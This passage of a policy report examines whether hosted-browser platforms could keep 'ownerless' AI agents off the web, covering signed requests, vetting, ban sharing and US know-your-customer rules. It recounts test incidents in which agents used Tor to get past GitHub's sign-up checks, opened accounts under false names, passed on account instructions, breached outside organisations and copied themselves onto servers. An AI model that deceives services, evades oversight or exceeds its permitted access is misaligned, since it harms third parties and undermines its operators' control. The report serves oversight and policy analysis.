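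The false accounts are especially relevant to hosted browsers because Browserbase's August 2025 terms let customers log in through GitHub, so a false GitHub identity might be enough to open a basic account there. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's post doesn't describe any agent trying to open a Browserbase account with a false GitHub identity, or using a hosted browser at all, though its technical report covers the 19 actions in more detail.

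One agent also left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Accounts can therefore pass between agents without a person arranging it. AISI could not determine when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and some tasks misled them into believing that no permitted solution existed.

### How investigators found the owners

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity connected with its test environment. Staff investigated and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files from the agents' account at Organization 1.

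OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and had found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These matches linked the break-in to OpenAI a week after it ended.

OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced the activity to the same type of test. They saw that agents were using the software-download service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. Identifying an agent's owner doesn't help much if the owner doesn't recognise how serious the problem is.

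AISI also identified its agents from its own monitoring. Tor hid the agent's origin from GitHub, but AISI's security team noticed that data was leaving through Tor. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, though the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. It later told GitHub about the agents, and GitHub helped remove what they had left behind.

In both incidents, the decisive records belonged to the organisation running the agents. The agents did not identify themselves to the websites with a signature. Once OpenAI and AISI had found the problem, they could read the records and stop the agents.

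No organisation would hold such records for an ownerless agent, so investigators would have to rely on the companies that supplied its computing power, browser or payment service.

Kasada, a bot-management company, claims that organisations can identify which AI model is generating automated traffic. Even if this works reliably, it would not identify who is responsible for the traffic. A company that runs its own model could search its records, but if a model's weights can be downloaded, there may be no central record of who is using it.

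### Has an ownerless agent rented a hosted browser?

None of the incidents or tests described here shows an ownerless agent renting a hosted browser. Perplexity is an identifiable company, hCaptcha's testers directed the agents they tested, and OpenAI and AISI were responsible for the agents that attacked outside organisations.

These cases don't rule out that it has happened. They came to light through complaints, research or an owner's monitoring, and a well-behaved ownerless agent might not be noticed in any of these ways.

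The evidence is better for the separate abilities an agent without an owner would need. Agents have copied themselves onto poorly secured servers, opened accounts under false names and used other people's online services. But these were different experiments, often run with safeguards switched off, and an organisation paid for the agents' computing power.

Signing up for a hosted browser may not require deception. daily.dev's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes a sign-up process at Browser Use designed to admit agents and keep humans out. Applicants receive a maths problem hidden in garbled text, which a language model can read much more easily than a person. Those who solve it get an API key and access to the free plan. An ownerless agent could pass this test honestly, and its correct answer would give Browser Use no reason to suspect that it had no owner.

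## Could these platforms be made to keep ownerless agents out?

Hosted browsers could keep ownerless agents out only if they were a chokepoint. An agent would have to need the service and have no good substitute for it. The platform would have to be able to tell the agent from a customer and have a reason to refuse it. Hosted browsers only partly meet these conditions.

### Does the agent need a hosted browser?

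An agent that breaks into machines and runs on them may never need a hosted browser. An agent that pays for its computing needs websites mainly for a few steps, such as opening an account with a cloud provider and adding a payment method. After that, it can usually order servers through the provider's API. If a browser platform identifies the agent a month later and closes its browser account, the agent still has the servers.

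An agent that earns its income on websites, perhaps by running errands for people who don't know it has no owner, needs a browser every day. Losing access would disrupt it much more than it would an agent that rarely uses one, and the platform would have many more sessions in which to notice something odd.

### What could it use instead?

A barrier at the platforms is only as strong as the best alternative to them.

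| Substitute | Cost | Reliability | Recognition by websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own browser on a rented machine | Chromium is free, and the agent may already pay for the machine | The agent has to maintain the browser and keep its own logins | None; sites see an unknown program in a data centre |
| Own browser on a machine it broke into | No rent | The machine's owner may find and remove it, along with any saved logins | None |
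| Residential proxies | Extra, on top of the browser | Household connections come and go | None; the address only looks more ordinary |
| A less careful platform | Much the same | Much the same, until sites start blocking the platform | Weak, and likely to get weaker |
| Sites' own APIs | Varies | High, because sites build them for programs | Not needed, but most require an account and a key |

In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes that foreign hackers who rent servers can "quickly move to replacement infrastructure" after an attack, because registration is temporary. A browser session should be even easier to replace, since the agent loses little except its saved logins.

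Moving agents to a less careful platform may still do some good. If careful platforms reject abusive customers, those customers gather on the less careful one, and sites can block it without turning away many honest visitors.

Disguise is the harder substitute to assess. Raman writes that half the industry still ships altered browsers and rotates residential IP addresses to look human, and he predicts that the next update to detection software will defeat these methods. His company sells signed access, which gives him a reason to say this. cside's tests suggest that disguise still works well enough for many purposes.

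The cost of losing recognition depends on how often the agent fails without it. Suppose each attempt at a task takes an hour, the graphics processor that runs the model costs $1.50 an hour, and the agent can repeat a failed attempt. The average cost of a completed task is then:

(model cost + browser cost) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A recognised browser at 12 cents an hour that succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.62 per attempt, or $1.80 per success ($1.62 ÷ 0.9). A self-run browser at 5 cents an hour that succeeds 10% of the time costs $1.55 per attempt, or $15.50 per success ($1.55 ÷ 0.1). The success rates and the 5 cents are invented, and real failures often come within seconds, which would narrow the gap. An agent that needs only one cloud account could easily afford $15.50, but one that earns a few dollars per errand could not. If a site turns away every unrecognised browser, no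 amount of spending on attempts will get the agent in, but signed traffic is probably still too rare for many sites to require it.

### Can the platform tell it from a customer?

Session recordings may not reveal that an agent has no owner. Even a good detector would mostly flag honest customers, because ownerless agents are presumably rare. Suppose there were five among the 10,000 customers Browserbase claims, and the detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 honest customers and four or five agents, so only about one flag in 23 would be right.

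Banning everyone the detector flagged would therefore be a bad policy, but the platform could ask each of them to join a short video call, since about a hundred calls is manageable. An agent with no owner would have nobody to send unless it found a person willing to appear for it.

### Does the platform have a reason to refuse it?

An ownerless agent that pays its bills and attracts no complaints is a good customer for a platform. The risk falls on the websites it might harm later, and on the public if such agents become common. Platforms have reason to fear losing Cloudflare's Verified status, but Cloudflare withdraws it for abuse, and an ownerless agent isn't necessarily abusive.

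If only one platform became strict, it would also lose customers to competitors with an easier sign-up. Pressure would have to come from someone who can influence all the platforms at once, which in practice means the bot-management companies, the largest websites or a government.

### Denying a browser or denying recognition

Nobody can stop an agent from running Chromium, which is free and open-source. Recognition from bot-management companies is harder to get, because only a few companies grant it and each cloud browser platform decides whose requests it will sign.

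Recognition can also give an agent much more access to websites. AWS (2025) announced that its firewall, which filters traffic for websites, "now automatically allows verified AI agent traffic", so a signed agent may get into a site whose owner never considered whether to admit it. By contrast, Lee and Becker announced that Cloudflare would block agents by default, even Verified ones, on pages with advertisements at domains new to its network.

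A platform could keep selling ordinary browsers to anyone, including people who pay anonymously from a wallet, but sign requests or supply a recognised fingerprint only for customers it has checked. An ownerless agent could still visit any site with weak defences, but it would no longer appear to have been vetted. This would achieve less than keeping such agents off the web, but it is much more feasible.

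### Making customers distinguishable

Customer-specific keys would let sites judge each customer separately. Kernel already supports them, but Amazon is moving more slowly. AWS writes that it is working with Cloudflare and other firewall companies to settle the format of customers' key directories. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser (US East 1)*, an entry in Botcrawl's bot directory, lists a signed identity for AgentCore browsers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. A site that relied on that identity could tell which region a request came from, but not which customer sent it.

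New keys are nearly free, so a blocked agent can return under another one. Sites can respond by restricting every new key, for example with a low request limit and no purchases for the first few months. An old key with a clean record then becomes worth protecting, but also worth stealing or selling. Keys don't keep out an ownerless agent that behaves well, since it would build up a clean record like any other customer.

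Cloudflare is also experimenting with a way for intermediaries to forward information about the end user in each request. It uses the Forwarded header, an existing internet standard for identifying whose request a relay is passing on. In the restaurant example, the header might carry a label for the woman who asked Instinct to book a table. If she were hoarding tables, the restaurant could block her label and keep serving Instinct's other users. Cloudflare hasn't announced which intermediaries are taking part or exactly what they forward.

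The restaurant would have to trust whoever fills in the header. Browserbase knows its customer, but it would have to get the woman's label from Instinct's maker. An ownerless agent that held the account could invent a new end user for every request. Browserbase could limit this by adding a label for the account itself that the customer can't change. A site could then block the whole account if its end users seemed fictitious.

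A permanent label would also let websites combine their records about the woman. Browserbase could prevent that by giving each website a different label for her, but then a ban on one site would not carry over to another.

### Vetting as a condition of Verified status

Cloudflare could require platforms to sign requests only for customers whose identity they have checked. Its present conditions cover how a bot identifies itself and behaves, but not how a platform chooses its customers. A rule aimed at ownerless agents would have to require a named person or company behind each account whose requests are signed. To catch agents whose owners have stopped watching them, it would also have to require a repeat check, perhaps every year, that a program couldn't easily pass.

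Cloudflare has made no such proposal, and its recent changes favour speed. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* reports that the company automated its review of applications in August 2026. According to Relevant Audience, operators now declare whether they are direct or intermediary, and Cloudflare gave no figures for how many it accepts or rejects. Software can confirm that a signature works, but it can't easily check whether a platform's staff really examine company documents. For that, Cloudflare would need auditors, or testers who apply to the platforms under false names to see whether anyone notices.

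The main argument against this remedy is that it would give Cloudflare too much power. Cloudflare also sells a hosted browser, which it named alongside similar products from Browserbase and Anchor Browser when it announced signed agents in 2025. A vetting rule would raise those competitors' costs, and audits might show Cloudflare who their customers are.

Agent Community, a website about AI agents, argues that Cloudflare's manual vetting and minimum traffic requirement for its label create a commercial moat. It objects that Cloudflare checks identities, sets the policy and supplies the analytics, though it grants that each choice is rational for a company in Cloudflare's position. Automated review may have weakened the complaint about manual vetting, but it doesn't address the concern that one company holds all three roles.

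When Browserbase announced a partnership with the login company Stytch, it described a web for agents that "doesn't have gatekeepers", with no proprietary registration. Any site can check a signature without Cloudflare's help, but that makes little difference if the site's owner relies on Cloudflare's list to decide whom to admit.

An independent standards body could write the vetting rules and appoint the auditors. Cloudflare would have to meet the same rules for Browser Run, and the auditors could confirm a platform's compliance without sharing its customer list. A rejected platform would need a way to appeal. These changes would make the arrangement fairer, although Cloudflare would still decide whether to use the standard on its own network.

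### Sharing abuse reports and bans

An agent that one platform removes can open an account at another the same day. The platforms could make this harder by telling each other about customers they have banned for fraud. They could also set up a common address for complaints, so a shop wouldn't have to work out which platform's browser had placed an order.

Browserbase has called for agent companies, bot-management companies and site owners to work together in this way, but it leaves open how they would do it. No shared list of banned customers appears to exist for hosted browsers.

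If platforms shared bans, one platform's mistake would spread to the others. A small developer whose account was used by a thief might lose access to every platform, and a competitor could try to get the developer banned with a false report. Platforms could reduce this danger by sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself whether to ban the customer. Bans on the shared list could expire after a year or two, and a banned customer should be able to see the accusation and answer it.

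The list would also need to identify customers by something they can't easily replace. A wallet or email address is useless for this because the agent can create another. A company registration number or a verified passport would work better, but a platform has those only if it asked for them when the customer opened the account. Even then, the list would miss ownerless agents that hadn't caused trouble, because nobody would have anything to report about them.

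### Proof of personhood that expires

AgentKit's main weakness for this purpose is that a human registers a wallet once and can then forget about it. Browserbase could require the human to renew the approval for each agent every month. The forgotten shopping agent would then lose its Verified browsers within a month of its owner losing interest. If an agent caused trouble, the issuer could cancel the credential without learning who the human was.

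People might sell their approval, confirming agents they knew nothing about for a few dollars a month. Limiting the number of agents each person can approve would make this less profitable, as would permanently banning sellers. These measures would raise the price of a false approval but wouldn't end the trade, and a harmed website would still have nobody to sue.

sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's ongoing work on a related kind of anonymous credential. The credential builds on Privacy Pass, a standard that lets a visitor show it has passed a check without showing who it is. One party carries out the check, another issues the tokens, and the website chooses which issuers to trust, so no single company has to control the system. A newer design called ACT would let a visitor prove it has a good history with a service without letting the service link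 its visits.

ACT would protect privacy better than a permanent key does, but it isn't a proof of personhood, so an ownerless agent with a clean history could pass. In the present version of Privacy Pass, each token works only once, so the visitor has to keep going back to the issuer. The designers want to remove this inconvenience, but these return visits could help find forgotten agents, because the issuer could ask for a human each time.

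### Letting agents read but not open accounts

Websites can also act without the platforms' help. A cloud provider could let agents read its price list but require a person to complete the sign-up. The check would then apply when an ownerless agent tries to obtain money or computing power, whichever browser it uses.

Some tools are already available. Cloudflare classifies bots by what they do, with "Agent" for visits on a user's behalf and "Transact" for checkouts and other transactions. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* describes further checks on new accounts. One detects throwaway email addresses, and another rates an address as low, medium or high risk based on its pattern and the infrastructure behind it. A random string of characters at a new domain looks riskier than a first name and surname at a well-known one.

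Cloudflare also gives each username on a site a scrambled identifier, which lets the site's owner follow one account's behaviour across many network addresses. Lee argues that attackers can change addresses easily but find it much harder to keep creating believable accounts. The identifier is different on every site, which protects users' privacy but prevents Cloudflare's customers from using it to share bans with each other. When Lee announced the tools, they were in early access for customers with Cloudflare's enterprise bot-management plan, so a small shop might not have them.

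A disguised agent would ignore a rule that applied only to agents, so checks on the account are more useful than checks on the browser, because a throwaway email address is suspicious whether a person or a program typed it. Account checks are still weak against an agent that opens one account with a respectable email address and a working card. To stop that agent, a cloud provider would have to check identity, as some financial services do.

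Honest users would also lose some convenience, since a man who wants an agent to register him with a new electricity supplier would have to finish the job himself. The supplier could keep his part short by letting the agent fill in the form and asking him only to confirm it, much as ChatGPT's users take over to enter a password. Sites that sell servers or move money have more reason to ask for a person's confirmation than a newspaper with a free newsletter.

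### Does the law require platforms to identify customers?

The United States has considered such a duty for cloud companies since January 2021, when Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Department to propose one. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal on 29 January 2024. It covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing resources such as servers and storage.

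*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policies, would require each US provider to run a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, network addresses and means of payment, which could be a cryptocurrency wallet. For a company, it would also need the names of people who exercise substantial control or own at least 25%. The provider would then have to verify these identities with documents or other evidence.

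The provider would also need procedures for customers it couldn't verify, including when to refuse or close an account. It would keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and periodically recheck some information. It could share threat information with other cloud providers.

As far as AGORA's entry and other public records show, the proposal has never become a binding rule, and the department doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended the national emergency behind the proposal and still listed Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken to address that emergency. It also recorded that a later order had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for other parts of the proposal, including reports about foreign customers who train large AI models.

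It is unclear whether the proposal would cover a hosted-browser platform. The definition requires that the customer can run software that is "not predefined". A platform could argue that its customers only direct a copy of Chromium that the platform chose. But Kernel's customers can add their own extensions, which looks more like running software of their choice. The bureau also intended a broad definition that included proxy services, so a platform might be covered because of the proxies it sells with its browsers. Amazon and Cloudflare sell other cloud services that the proposal would clearly cover, but that wouldn't settle how it applied to their browsers.

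Even if the rule covered these platforms, it would have large gaps. Providers would have to verify only foreign customers. They would need to use reasonable care in checking anyone's claim to be American, but an agent with a convincing American identity could avoid the rest of the process. The rule defines an account as a "formal business relationship" with a person, which might not include a session bought anonymously from a wallet. Foreign platforms, including foreign subsidiaries of American companies, would not count as US providers.

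A newer rule has already taken effect, but it concerns advanced AI chips. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send such chips to foreign data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. If a data centre can't provide enough information to show compliance, the supplier must assume it doesn't comply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the rule became binding on 19 November 2026 and that companies may need to learn about their customers' customers.

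The rule wouldn't require a browser platform to check anyone, because a hosted browser needs no advanced AI chips. The small model in Air and colleagues' experiment needs just one graphics processor, which is also far below the scale the rule targets. The rule is relevant here as a precedent because the government has now given suppliers a reason to look beyond their immediate customer, where responsibility for a hosted browser also becomes unclear. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of the rule. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand that authority, hasn't become law.

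### The case against stricter checks

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, supported the 2024 proposal's aim but objected to much of its method. According to CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, providers would have to ask American users for proof of identity too, because they couldn't otherwise tell who was foreign. CDT also objected to storing so much personal information for so long, and warned that the duty to report on AI training could conflict with an American law that protects customer records.

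These objections are stronger for hosted browsers. A company that rents out servers may know little about what happens on them, but Browserbase can replay a session. If it also kept a copy of every customer's passport, a thief or an overreaching government could link a named person to the clinics, lawyers and political groups whose pages an agent had visited. Anonymous access is valuable to people who have done nothing wrong, and ending it to stop a few agents would be hard to justify while no ownerless agent is known to have rented a browser.

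Small developers would also suffer. Bright Data rejects personal projects for its residential network, and a student couldn't easily meet requirements written for companies. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the Commerce Department's proposal, notes that most of the trade body's members are small or medium-sized businesses. The department had acknowledged that some providers would face compliance costs. It planned to let each provider design checks to suit its size and risks, and to exempt those with good enough measures against abuse.

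Both problems are smaller if platforms check only the customers who want websites to recognize them. A student could still test a program in an ordinary browser, and a person with a private errand could still pay from a wallet. But they would meet more CAPTCHAs than a vetted company. As more sites came to expect signatures, the ordinary browser would become less useful, and anonymous access could remain allowed but be of very little use.

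Strict rules could also push honest agents back into disguise. Browserbase argues that agents will identify themselves only if sites don't punish them indiscriminately for it. Cloudflare's default block on pages with advertisements already gives some agents a reason not to. If signing also required a passport and a two-week review, a small company might have its agent imitate a human visitor instead. Ownerless agents would then be harder to pick out among the disguised agents of ordinary businesses. Customers will have little reason to accept vetting unless it brings a benefit that disguise can't match, such as reliable access to checkouts.

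### Who pays for vetting, and who gains?

The platform would pay for the checks, and its customers would face delays and higher prices. Most of the benefit would go to websites, through fewer fraudulent orders and false accounts, and to people whose cards or identities criminals might otherwise have used. Platforms will therefore tend to do less vetting than would be best overall, unless websites reward them for it.

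The total cost might be modest. If one check cost $50 (an invented figure), checking 10,000 customers would cost Browserbase $500,000, or about 1% of the annual revenue that Sacra estimates. But a customer on the $20-a-month plan would take two and a half months to bring in $50, and one on the free plan would never cover the cost. Platforms would probably either charge for the checks or limit them to customers on expensive plans, as Browserbase in effect already does with Verified browsers.

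Some companies would gain whether or not the checks kept ownerless agents out. Bot-management companies could sell a more trustworthy label, and large platforms could absorb a cost that might drive out a small competitor. Companies that sell identity checks would get new customers. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* already promotes the proposed American rule to AI businesses, calling the direction of travel "unambiguous", although the proposal is nearly three years old and still isn't law.
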